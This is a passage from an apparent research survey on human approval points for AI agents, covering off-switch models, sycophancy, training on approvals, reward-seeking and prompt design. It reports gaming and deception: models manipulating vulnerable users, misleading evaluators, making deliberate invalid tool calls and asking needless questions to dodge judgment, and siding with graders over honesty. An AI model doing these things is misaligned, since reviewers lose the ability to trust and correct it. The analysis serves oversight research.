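Garber and colleagues also prove that giving either side more possible messages never lowers the best average payoff, because the two can ignore the new messages and do what they did before. However, limited communication can reduce how often the agent asks.

In the paper's example, the agent observes A, B or C, and the user observes 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The table gives the payoffs from acting, already multiplied by the probability of what the agent observes. The average payoff is the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

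| User observes | Agent observes A | Agent observes B | Agent observes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

With no messages, the agent should always ask. The user approves only after observing 4, and the average payoff is 30/4 = 7.5.

If the agent can send one of two messages, it can tell the user whether it has observed A or B, and act without asking when it observes C. It then asks less often than it did without messages, and the payoff rises to (15 + 15 + 9)/4 = 9.75. With three messages, the agent can report exactly what it has observed and go back to always asking, which raises the payoff to 10.25. Garber and colleagues set up the example so that C can be as likely as one wants, and when C is very likely, an agent with two messages hardly ever asks.

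The paper's numbers don't quite prove the point, because an agent with two messages would also average 9.75 if it always asked, using the same message for A and C. Changing each −1 in the table to −0.75 breaks the tie in favour of acting alone on C, and always asking is still best when there are no messages.

Messages from the user can have the opposite effect. In another of the paper's examples, the user can send one of two messages before the agent chooses. The best agent then asks in more situations than it would without the messages, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.3. But if the user could tell the agent everything, the agent would have no need to ask.

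### What this means for an approval point

The theorem concerns the best payoff a perfectly coordinated pair could reach in a single round, with free messages and no mistakes. It doesn't show that a real reviewer and agent would reach that payoff, or that the agent would ask more often. It covers messages sent before the agent decides whether to ask, such as a constraint stated earlier in the session. The reviewer can still answer a request only with yes or no, so the theorem doesn't cover an edit or a redirection given as the reply.

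The argument behind it does extend to replies. A reviewer can leave an edit button unused, so gaining a new option can't lower the best payoff. But the agent may still ask less often, as a variation on the shop example shows. Deleting the orders has the same odds and payoffs as before, and redirecting the agent to the archive is worth +4 if orders are under dispute and the archive works. There is a 20% chance that the archive is broken, in which case redirecting the agent would destroy the disputed records, with a payoff of −20. Only the agent knows whether the archive works.

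| Plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always ask, with only yes or no | 6 |
| Always ask, with a redirection available | 6 |
| Ask only if the archive works, otherwise delete without asking | 0.8 × 7.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.48 |
| Always ask, and say whether the archive works | 0.8 × 7.6 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.28 |

The redirection adds nothing in the second plan because using it would be worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8 on average, so the reviewer won't risk it. In the third plan, the reviewer can use it safely because the agent asks only when the archive works. So if the agent can't describe the archive, adding the redirection makes it best for the agent to ask less often and to delete the orders without asking whenever the archive is broken. Adding one sentence about the state of the archive to the approval prompt would make it best to ask every time.

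### When the reviewer would say yes anyway

An agent may also decide not to ask because it expects the reviewer to miss the problem. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is failing. If the robot takes an item from the top shelf, the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see the damage and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. Retrieving the item is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the operator expects:

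0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

An operator who treats the request as routine will approve it. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so a robot that predicts the approval doesn't ask and goes ahead with the dangerous retrieval.

The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The request is then a warning, and an operator who cares about the damage will stop the robot. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its operator is such a person. Compared with never asking, the arrangement gains an average of:

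0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

A wider choice of replies wouldn't help an operator who sees nothing wrong with the proposal. Requests also stop working as warnings if the agent sends them for everything, which may be part of the problem with prompts that users approve 97% of the time. Tong considers two ways the operator could learn to take requests seriously over repeated rounds. The operator might see enough accidents to revise the 30% estimate, or the robot might start asking only about hazards, so that its first request changes how the operator treats the next one. The robot in this model can't explain what it has found. A software agent usually can, so the operator wouldn't have to guess what a request means.

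Tong's simple thresholds for when to ask apply only if the operator's only possible correction is to stop the robot. When the operator can choose among other actions, Tong's method finds the best one-round arrangement by comparing every combination of when the robot asks and when the operator steps in.

Other researchers avoid making deference depend on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use a person's limited capacity for oversight, without requiring the agent to be unsure of that person's preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, in which the agent has a small set of utilities designed to guarantee that it accepts correction. An agent built this way would have a reason to keep the off switch working even if it expected to learn nothing from the reviewer's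 reply.

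## Does correction teach agents to please their approvers?

An agent can usually win a reviewer's approval by doing the job well, but it can also win approval in other ways when the reviewer is mistaken, rushed or missing a fact. An agent over-fits to its approvers when it learns what a particular reviewer will approve instead of what serves the task or the people the task is for.

Correction can lead an agent to please its approvers within a session, when the agent gives way to a reviewer who is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. Training can also teach a model to please reviewers, if the developer rewards it for what they approve.

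Adapting to the person the agent works for is different. Suppose the online shop's reviewer wants deletions in small batches, with a count of the affected rows first. An agent that learns this is doing its job. If the agent learns that the same reviewer never reads proposals headed "routine clean-up", that is also true, but using it would defeat the purpose of the review. One test is whether the reviewer would be content to find out what the agent had learned and how it was using it. The customers' interests matter too, since a reviewer might happily approve a deletion that destroys a customer's evidence in a dispute.

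### Giving way to a mistaken reviewer

Following an instruction isn't sycophantic when the decision belongs to the reviewer. The shop can choose to archive its old orders, and the agent can do so even if deleting them would have been simpler. But whether the archive is complete is a question of fact. Suppose the agent has archived the orders and checked the count, and the reviewer replies, "That's wrong, some are missing." If the agent apologizes and starts again without rechecking, it may abandon correct work.

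The objection is still evidence. Say the agent was 90% sure that the archive was complete, and that this reviewer objects to 80% of faulty work and 10% of sound work. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the archive is complete falls to:

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

That is reason enough to check the archive again, but not to redo it. If the reviewer only repeats the objection, the agent learns little more, because whatever caused the first objection probably caused the second. An agent that treated the repetition as independent evidence would lower its confidence to about 12% and give up, so a reviewer could win any argument by repeating an objection. A specific objection such as "The March orders are missing" is more useful, because the agent can check it by counting the March orders.

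Agents can also be too stubborn. Jiang and colleagues' models often returned to an answer after being told it was wrong. A test of sycophancy therefore has to separate answers a model gives because someone suggested them from mistakes it would have made anyway.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this by asking the same multiple-choice arithmetic question with two different wrong hints, such as "Another person suggested D." For a wrong answer w, they compare:

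hint influence = P(answer w | hint w) − P(answer w | a different wrong hint)

A model that ignores hints scores zero, however bad it is at arithmetic. A model that always follows them scores one.

The researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on such questions and rewarded it only for correct answers. They varied how often the hints in training were right and ran each version three times.

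| Hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
| Right 10% of the time | 0 of 3 |
| Right 25% of the time | 0 of 3 |
| Right 50% of the time | 1 of 3 |
| Right 75% of the time | 2 of 3 |
| Right 90% of the time | 2 of 3 |

Following the hint probably earned the model rewards before it had learned the arithmetic, because a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. This happened even though nobody rewarded agreement itself. The model was capable of learning the arithmetic, since the version trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly.

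Many agents work with reviewers who are usually right, which gives them a similar incentive to defer. An agent that always gave way to a reviewer who was right in 90% of disputes would be right just as often without checking anything. The experiment is only indirect evidence about this, because it used one tiny model and gave the hints before the model answered. It doesn't measure how often a current agent abandons correct work after an objection.

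### How training on approvals goes wrong

Suppose the shop's agent can make one of two proposals. Proposal A is worth 10 to the shop, but it takes effort to understand, and reviewers approve it 60% of the time. Proposal B is worth 6, and reviewers approve it 95% of the time. A refused proposal is worth nothing.

| Proposal | Worth if approved | Approval rate | Average worth to the shop | Average reward, at 1 per approval |
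|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60% | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 6 | 95% | 5.7 | 0.95 |

An agent rewarded for approval picks B, although the shop gets more on average from A. The loss is small here, but the reward does not limit it. If B were worth only 1, the agent would still pick it, and the shop would average 0.95 instead of the 6 it could get from A.

The same reward discourages the agent from making good use of a refusal. If it proposed A and fell back on B when the reviewer said no, the shop would get:

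0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.95 × 6 = 8.28

This assumes that the reviewer approves B at the usual rate after refusing A. A developer who scored only the first reply would still give this strategy 0.60 and B alone 0.95.

The drift towards B can be gradual. In one simple method, the developer keeps the approved runs and trains the model to imitate them. If the agent starts by proposing A and B equally often, B's share after one round is:

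0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.61

Each further round multiplies the odds of B by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. If the model imitates perfectly, B's share reaches 91% after five rounds and 99% after ten. Over those ten rounds, the average worth of a proposal falls from 5.85 to 5.70, but a developer who watched only the approval rate would see it rise from 77.5% to almost 95% and think the agent was improving.

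Training can also spread habits that reviewers never meant to encourage. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking and compare it to the work of Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who bred foxes only for tameness and got floppy ears and spotted coats as well. They show that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes it. For a trait that anyone can read off the output, the equation reduces to:

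change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an output has, and ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait gain probability.

Suppose B proposals always carry the heading "routine clean-up" and A proposals never do. In the first round of imitation, ω is 0.95/0.775, or about 1.23, for B and 0.60/0.775, or about 0.77, for A. The covariance is the average of ω × s minus the product of their averages:

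0.5 × 1.226 − 1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

The heading's share rises from 50% to 61% even if no reviewer ever reads the heading. If reviewers later start to trust the heading, the agent will already be in the habit of using it.

In the arithmetic experiment, the sum of these covariances over training was within 0.016 of the measured change in hint influence. Because the formula uses the updated model's probabilities, it can explain a change only after it has happened and can't predict which habits a planned training run will produce.

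Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored behaviour more likely. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

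An agent that heads its requests "routine clean-up" might get approval for deletions but not for refunds or code changes. If training covered 20 kinds of task equally, this habit would help in a twentieth of the runs, while working out what the reviewer wants to see would help in all of them. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a mathematical toy model, where reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out rare, provided training is diverse enough.

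### Models trained on people's reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, similar to thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

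That makes the behaviour hard to find. A developer who checked how a model treated 30 random users would have a 55% chance of missing the vulnerable 2% entirely (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). At an approval point, the vulnerable person might be a reviewer who approves without reading. The study shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how common this is in real products.

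Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a score meant to reflect people's judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which used human evaluators, found that because the score was imperfect, models learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong.

To test whether the score was the cause, the researchers also trained models by rewarding an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness rose, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. This training didn't reward good explanations, so evaluators of the question-answering task often chose "unsure".

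This supports the view that models learn to persuade because developers reward persuasion. It also shows a drawback of leaving approval out of the reward. A reviewer has to understand a proposal to know when to stop it, and an agent trained only on results may get better at the work without getting better at explaining it.

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how real users respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that turns user interactions into reward signals, then updates, tests and releases the model, all in about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the training raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

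Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as bad examples instead. If a developer trained only on completed approval requests, an agent could similarly avoid a bad score by keeping unpromising requests from reaching a reviewer.

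The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model does better by asking, whether or not it needs the answer. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

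In the off-switch game, a robot defers because the user knows something it doesn't, but Composer could ask a question just to avoid being judged. So an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily more open to correction.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". This was true of broken calls and missing edits, which show up in monitoring. A model that learned to write falsely reassuring descriptions would be harder to catch, because users would keep more of its edits and complain less, which would look like improvement, at least until something broke.

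Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. These could learn a company's coding conventions, which would be legitimate adaptation. They would also learn from fewer reviewers, so one team's blind spots would affect the model more.

### Pursuing the task or the grader

A model can learn a habit that scores well without reasoning about scores. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the conclusion. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which means taking unintended actions that earn a high reward. For example, a model that considers faking a test result but decides against it because the grader would notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Meinke also calls reward-seeking "grader-sycophancy" and warns that a reward-seeking model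 may behave well under oversight but badly when it expects oversight to be absent or easy to fool.

A reward-seeking model is hard to recognize, because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make the two conflict. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the automated grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks and measure:

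gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f and users don't − rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The conflict is important because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too and change its style to serve them, which is legitimate adaptation. The researchers put the beliefs in training documents because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

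The researchers then examined checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, although the trend varied between evaluations. As a control, they also measured the models' preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which changed comparatively little.

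In one test of honesty, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while leadership valued completing the task.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
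|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), it grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. Højmark and colleagues mostly compare gaps in log-odds because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it learned from the documents, so the 87% figure doesn't show that they made it dishonest. The striking result is the drop to 9% when the model believed that honesty would score well, which suggests that its honesty depended on the score.

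In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Other training runs may not have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and didn't find the effect. If the prediction about diversity is right, less varied training could explain the difference, but the replication doesn't isolate a cause.

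The grader in these experiments is also automated, while the reviewer at an approval point is a person. Højmark and colleagues treat the user as an authority separate from the grader, and the late o3 checkpoints often sided with the grader against users. Such a model might not try especially hard to please its reviewer. But if a developer used approvals as the reward, the reviewer would become part of the grader, and a model that had learned to look for the grader's preferences would have an incentive to look for the reviewer's.

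### Is a redirection worse than a veto?

None of these experiments compares redirections with vetoes. They do suggest what could go wrong with each.

An agent learns more about the reviewer from a redirection than from a veto. If the reviewer writes "archive them instead, one month at a time, and send me the count", the agent learns which method and batch size the reviewer prefers and that a count reassures them. Some of this information may help the shop, and some may only help the agent make its next proposal look right to this reviewer. A veto gives the agent much less of both kinds of information.

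A redirection also gives a sycophantic agent something specific to agree with. The arithmetic model could follow a wrong hint because the hint named an answer. If someone had said only "not B", the model would still have had to choose among three options. Similarly, if the reviewer is mistaken, a veto may block a good deletion, while a redirection may send the shop's orders to a broken archive.

The next approval is also weaker evidence. If the reviewer asks for an archive and the agent proposes that, the reviewer will probably say yes because it was their own idea. A developer who counted that approval as a full success would reward the agent for repeating the reviewer's plan, including any mistakes in it.

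On the other side, an agent that receives only vetoes has to guess what was wrong, and guessing can turn into a search for whatever gets through. Suppose a careful reviewer catches a bad deletion 90% of the time. If the agent resubmits it with a new description each time, and the reviewer judges each version independently, the chance that at least one of five gets approved is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If training then rewards the approved version, the agent learns which wording got approved but still has no information that some of the orders were under dispute.

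A reviewer who gives a reason can help the agent focus on the task instead of on pleasing the reviewer. "Archive them, because some are under dispute" gives the agent a fact that it can check in the database and use with a different reviewer. If no orders are under dispute, the agent can report the mistake before it builds an archive. A redirection without a reason helps less, since "archive them instead" might reflect a legal duty or one person's habit.

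The main danger is rewarding the agent for approval, rather than redirecting it. A fuller reply helps the agent both serve the task and please the reviewer, and where the two conflict, a reward for approval favours pleasing the reviewer. A veto limits what the agent can learn about the reviewer's quirks, but it also leaves the agent with little to learn from except whether the reviewer said yes. A redirection with a reason seems clearly better than a veto if the agent uses the reply only to finish the current job. Whether it is still better when the developer also trains on approvals is less certain and calls for an experiment.

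### A test with new reviewers

Such an experiment could start with several copies of one agent and one set of tasks. The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to reply with vetoes, edits, redirections or redirections with reasons, and train one copy on each kind of reply. Every copy would need the same number of replies or, because redirections take longer to write, the same amount of reviewers' time.

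Afterwards, each copy would make proposals to the reviewers who had trained it and to new ones. The researchers would also check each proposal against facts that neither group could see, such as a complete list of disputes. This gives two measures:

personal over-fitting = approval by familiar reviewers − approval by new reviewers

shared over-fitting = approval by new reviewers − share of proposals that serve the task

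The second measure is necessary because new reviewers may have the same weaknesses as the old ones. If a confident explanation persuades nearly everyone, an agent that learns to write one will do equally well with both groups.

Here is a possible result for two of the copies, with invented numbers:

| Replies in training | Familiar reviewers approve | New reviewers approve | Proposals that serve the task | Personal over-fitting | Shared over-fitting |
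|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 80% | 76% | 60% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Redirections | 92% | 80% | 72% | 12 points | 8 points |

In this case, the agent trained on redirections would have learned more of its reviewers' quirks but would still serve the shop better. A study that reported only the drop between familiar and new reviewers would wrongly suggest that vetoes work better.

The tasks should also include deliberately wrong corrections. For example, some reviewers could redirect the agent to a broken archive and others to a second unsuitable place. As with the two wrong hints, the researchers could then see whether the agent followed the correction or made its own error. The new reviewers should include some who are hurried or easily persuaded, because Williams and Carroll's models misbehaved only with the people on whom the misbehavior worked.

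### Reducing the incentive to please

The simplest precaution is to leave approvals out of the reward. The agent can still follow a reviewer's reply during the session, and the developer can base the reward on something else, such as whether the archive was complete and the storage was free. In the example of A and B, a reward based on actual worth to the shop would favour A. But some results take months to appear, and the study of misled evaluators suggests the developer would also need to train the agent to explain itself.

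If approvals do count, using several reviewers makes one person's quirks less profitable. Suppose a misleading description fools each reviewer 30% of the time, independently. The chance that it fools a majority of three is:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%

If all three have to approve, the chance falls to 2.7%. If the reviewers share a blind spot, so that either all of them are fooled or none are, the chance stays at 30% under either rule. Three people from the same team, looking at the same uninformative prompt, may be closer to that case.

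*MONA* (2025) proposes a change to the timing of approval. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for rewards that arrive later. This lets an agent learn a sequence of steps in which the early ones only make sense because they help it cheat at the end. Under *MONA*, each action earns only:

reward = immediate reward + approval

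The approval is an overseer's judgment of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer judges the action before seeing the outcome, so a good final score can't justify a strange earlier step.

Suppose the agent can tag old orders as "stale" before it proposes deleting them. The tag adds nothing useful, but it raises the chance of approval from 60% to 95%. If an approved deletion earns 10 and tagging costs 0.1, ordinary training favours the tag:

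- Without the tag: 0.60 × 10 = 6.0
- With the tag: 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 = 9.4

Under *MONA*, the tagging step gets no credit for the later approval. If the overseer sees no point in the step, they add no reward for it, so its total reward is −0.1 and the agent has no reason to learn it.

The overseer can still misjudge a single step. If the tag looks like sensible housekeeping and earns an approval of 1, the agent will learn to add it. *MONA* accepts this risk, on the view that single-step cheating is easier to deal with than cheating spread over many steps. The method limits an agent's ability to set up its reviewers over time, but the agent can still learn to write a single proposal that appeals to them. The agent may also never learn a useful strategy that the overseer doesn't understand.

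A developer who has spotted a bad habit can penalize it. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the unwanted trait from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score

For a proposal headed "routine clean-up", a penalty λ above 0.35 would reduce B's reward from 0.95 to below A's 0.60. But the agent could drop the heading and keep proposing B. The penalty would then remove the habit the developer had noticed without removing the incentive behind it.

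Training can also target honesty and openness to correction directly. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data about beneficial traits into a model's ordinary training. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and did better on tests of reward hacking and deception. A developer may therefore be able to train an agent that both accepts correction and tells its reviewer uncomfortable truths.

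Sycophancy is easier to reduce when researchers can measure it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the problems and worked on larger models and on tests that the agents hadn't used. The agents could compare methods because public benchmarks existed. Measuring whether an agent has over-fitted to one shop's reviewers would require a separate test, with that shop's facts and some reviewers who are new to the agent.

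## When is a richer reply worth its cost?

A reviewer who writes "archive them, because some are under dispute" gives the agent a fact it can use, but pressing "no" is much faster. Designers of approval prompts have to decide which replies to offer. Each addition to a plain yes or no takes more time, leads to more mistakes or makes it less clear who decided what.

### The case for a bare veto

A veto takes one keystroke, and the harness blocks the action even if the agent misreads the veto. A veto is also easy to audit, because an auditor only has to confirm from the log that the reviewer refused the command and that it didn't run. To audit a constraint, the auditor would have to interpret its wording and judge whether every later action complied.

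A mistaken veto usually does less harm than a mistaken edit. If the reviewer wrongly refuses the order deletion, the orders stay in the table and the job runs late. But if the reviewer mistypes an edit, the harness runs a command that neither the agent nor the reviewer intended. A veto loses this advantage when doing nothing is unsafe, for example when the shop is about to run out of storage.

The agent learns little from a veto and may propose the same deletion in another form. A veto works best when the reviewer wants to stop something and doesn't mind what the agent does next.

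### What the fuller replies cost

An edit fixes the current action without another round of proposals. A constraint can prevent the same mistake later, and a redirection can give the agent an option it hadn't considered. But all three take time. In Felder and colleagues' study, reviewing and revising a plan took more than twice as long with the tool that invited detailed comments.

The agent can also misread or ignore what the reviewer writes. Three of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI in a study by Mozannar and colleagues complained that the agent didn't incorporate their changes to its plan. Reviewers make mistakes too. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment made correct plans worse by editing them.

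An edit also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose the edited command deletes the wrong orders. The agent chose the table and the cut-off date, and the reviewer added a condition. A log that contains only the final command doesn't show who wrote which part. Responsibility is even less clear after a redirection, because the reviewer asked for an archive and the agent decided how to build it.

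### When a constraint pays for itself

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the shop's agent keeps proposing deletions that include disputed orders, and the reviewer spends 5 extra seconds each time refusing and pasting in the same correction. Writing "never delete records under dispute" takes 30 seconds. The constraint pays for itself after this many later prompts:

break-even = time to write / (chance the agent obeys × time saved per prompt)

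If the agent always obeys, the break-even point is 30 / 5 = 6 prompts. If it obeys 60% of the time, the break-even point is 30 / (0.6 × 5) = 10 prompts. In a session with only four such prompts, the richer reply would take more time than it saved. The reviewer could also save the constraint in an instruction file. That would take another 20 seconds and raise the break-even point from 10 to about 17 prompts, but prompts in later sessions would count towards it.

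Besides taking time, a constraint may make the reviewer less careful. Suppose that without one, every proposed deletion includes disputed orders and the reviewer misses the problem 10% of the time. With a constraint that the agent obeys 60% of the time, only 40% of the proposals are bad. But if the reviewer trusts the constraint and misses more than a quarter of those, more bad deletions get through than before (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10), even if the constraint saves time overall.

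Yan's experiment with permission rules is the closest real measurement, although participants chose settings rather than writing sentences. Rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. Participants with rules spent 128.8 seconds, including setup, and those who reviewed every action spent 142.1. After adjustment, the estimated saving was 12.9 seconds, but the uncertainty ranged from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21. Yan expects the saving to grow over more days, since people set the rules only once. But participants with rules also let more overreach through, so a designer who compared only the number of prompts would have chosen the less protective system.

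### Matching the reply to the situation

Reversibility matters most, because it determines whether a correction can wait. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes logging low-risk steps and checking them afterwards, while requiring a preview or approval for high-impact ones. It also recommends making more actions reversible through drafts, dry runs and recycle bins. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific workflows that follows a similar rule. Its agents always ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

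Users seem to want this distinction. Half of the participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study thought that adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval, while several wanted to approve payments. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. How much attention people give an action is a less reliable guide to how much oversight it needs, because the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted their oversight not only to the risk but also to how much time they had.

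An edit is enough for a problem that comes up once, such as a wrong cut-off date, but a recurring problem, such as disputed orders that turn up every month, justifies a constraint.

The reviewer also has to consider whether the objection is to the action or to the plan. Someone who wants the orders archived gains little by editing one deletion, because the agent will soon propose the next. A redirection is more useful, especially early on. The model in *When Should Users Check?* helps explain why. Leaving aside the rest of the task, the expected time for a stretch of steps that ends in a check is:

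time = confirm + Σ P(first error at step m) × (diagnose up to m + correct + redo from m)

The earlier an error occurs, the more work the agent has to redo once the user finds it. In the experiment, checks along the way cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The simulated agents made mistakes on 7% to 12.5% of their steps, so a more reliable agent would need fewer checks. The model counts only time, but a check before an irreversible deletion may be worthwhile even if it rarely saves time.

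| Situation | Suggested reply |
|---|---|
| The action is irreversible and the reviewer doesn't know the right alternative | Veto, with a reason if there is one |
| The action is irreversible but needs one small, known change | Edit, followed by a fresh preview |
| The same objection keeps coming up | Constraint, saved as a harness rule if software can check it |
| The whole approach is wrong | Redirection, as early as possible |
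| The action is easy to undo | Let it run and correct it afterwards |

These pairings are a proposal based on the arguments above, and none of the studies tested them as a set.

### Prompts that combine replies

A designer can combine a veto with an explanation by adding an optional comment field to the "no" button, as Claude Code and LangChain already do. The harness enforces the refusal, the model reads the reason, and a reviewer in a hurry can leave the field empty. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, four of the 12 participants asked for a third option at prompts that offered only approve or disapprove. This suggests that some reviewers want to give a fuller reply, but it doesn't show that doing so improves the results.

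Three participants also found it excessive to approve a plan again after asking for the change themselves. But a second approval lets the reviewer check that the agent didn't ignore the request. Showing only what changed might make the second review less tedious, though this is untested.

A reviewer can also combine approval of an action with a choice of how far the approval extends, such as once, for this task or always. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested a related choice with a system called ConLeash, which describes each tool call by what it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. A user who approves a call can limit the permission to one file, for example, or extend it to a folder. ConLeash then runs later calls inside that boundary without a prompt and prompts the user again for calls outside it.

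In a 16-person study, participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions when it was limited in scope, compared with 13.3% when it covered the whole tool, as in an ordinary prompt. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through without asking because they fell within an existing boundary. The study measured choices, so it doesn't show how much harm the boundaries would prevent in ordinary work. ConLeash also can't limit permissions by time, such as "allow for today", so the evidence is stronger for letting reviewers choose what a permission covers than for letting them choose how long it lasts.

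Yan proposes that the system suggest a narrower rule after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient but still asking about new ones. Users also need to be able to change or revoke an "always" approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research proposals and found that only six clearly let users do this.

An agent can also restate a rule before applying it. Told "never delete records under dispute", it might reply that it will not delete disputed rows from the orders table. The reviewer would notice that this omits customer emails and could correct it. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that works this way for permissions. A user types "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", a language model drafts the formal permission, and the user can change it before it takes effect.

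The best evidence for restating comes from research on planning. *VeriPlan* (2025) tested a system with a component that translates a user's rules into a formal version and lets the user check the translation. The 12 participants rated the system significantly lower on performance, usefulness and satisfaction without this component. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of checking the translation from the benefit of having one.

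ConLeash correctly compiled and enforced 45 of the 48 constraints that study participants wrote. The other three were worded too vaguely, such as "don't touch my photos", and restating the rule to the reviewer could reveal such problems immediately. ConLeash also tests its draft rules on example actions written by a language model. A designer could show the reviewer a few of these, such as "delete a disputed order: blocked" and "include it in the sales report: allowed". The study did not try this, but it would address both under-generalization and over-generalization.

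### What an approval covers after an edit

An agent may hold the password or key for an action that a person approves elsewhere. A log entry that "Alice approved" doesn't establish which version she approved or what she saw. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose storing each approval with the evidence shown to the reviewer, the version of the policy in force and the path the agent took. Only a separate program, the commit adapter, holds the credential for the irreversible action. It runs the action if four conditions hold:

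- The agent's path passed through the required approval point.
- The reviewer decided under the policy version and the set of earlier records that the system fixed at the start.
- The action is identical to the one the reviewer approved.
- If the approval reuses an earlier decision, the context matches and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. If it comes from an automatic rule, the rule's checks have passed.

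For an edit, the record contains digital fingerprints of the original, the change and the result. The adapter accepts only the result, and any later alteration voids the approval. The record also helps with responsibility, because an auditor can see what the agent proposed and what the reviewer changed.

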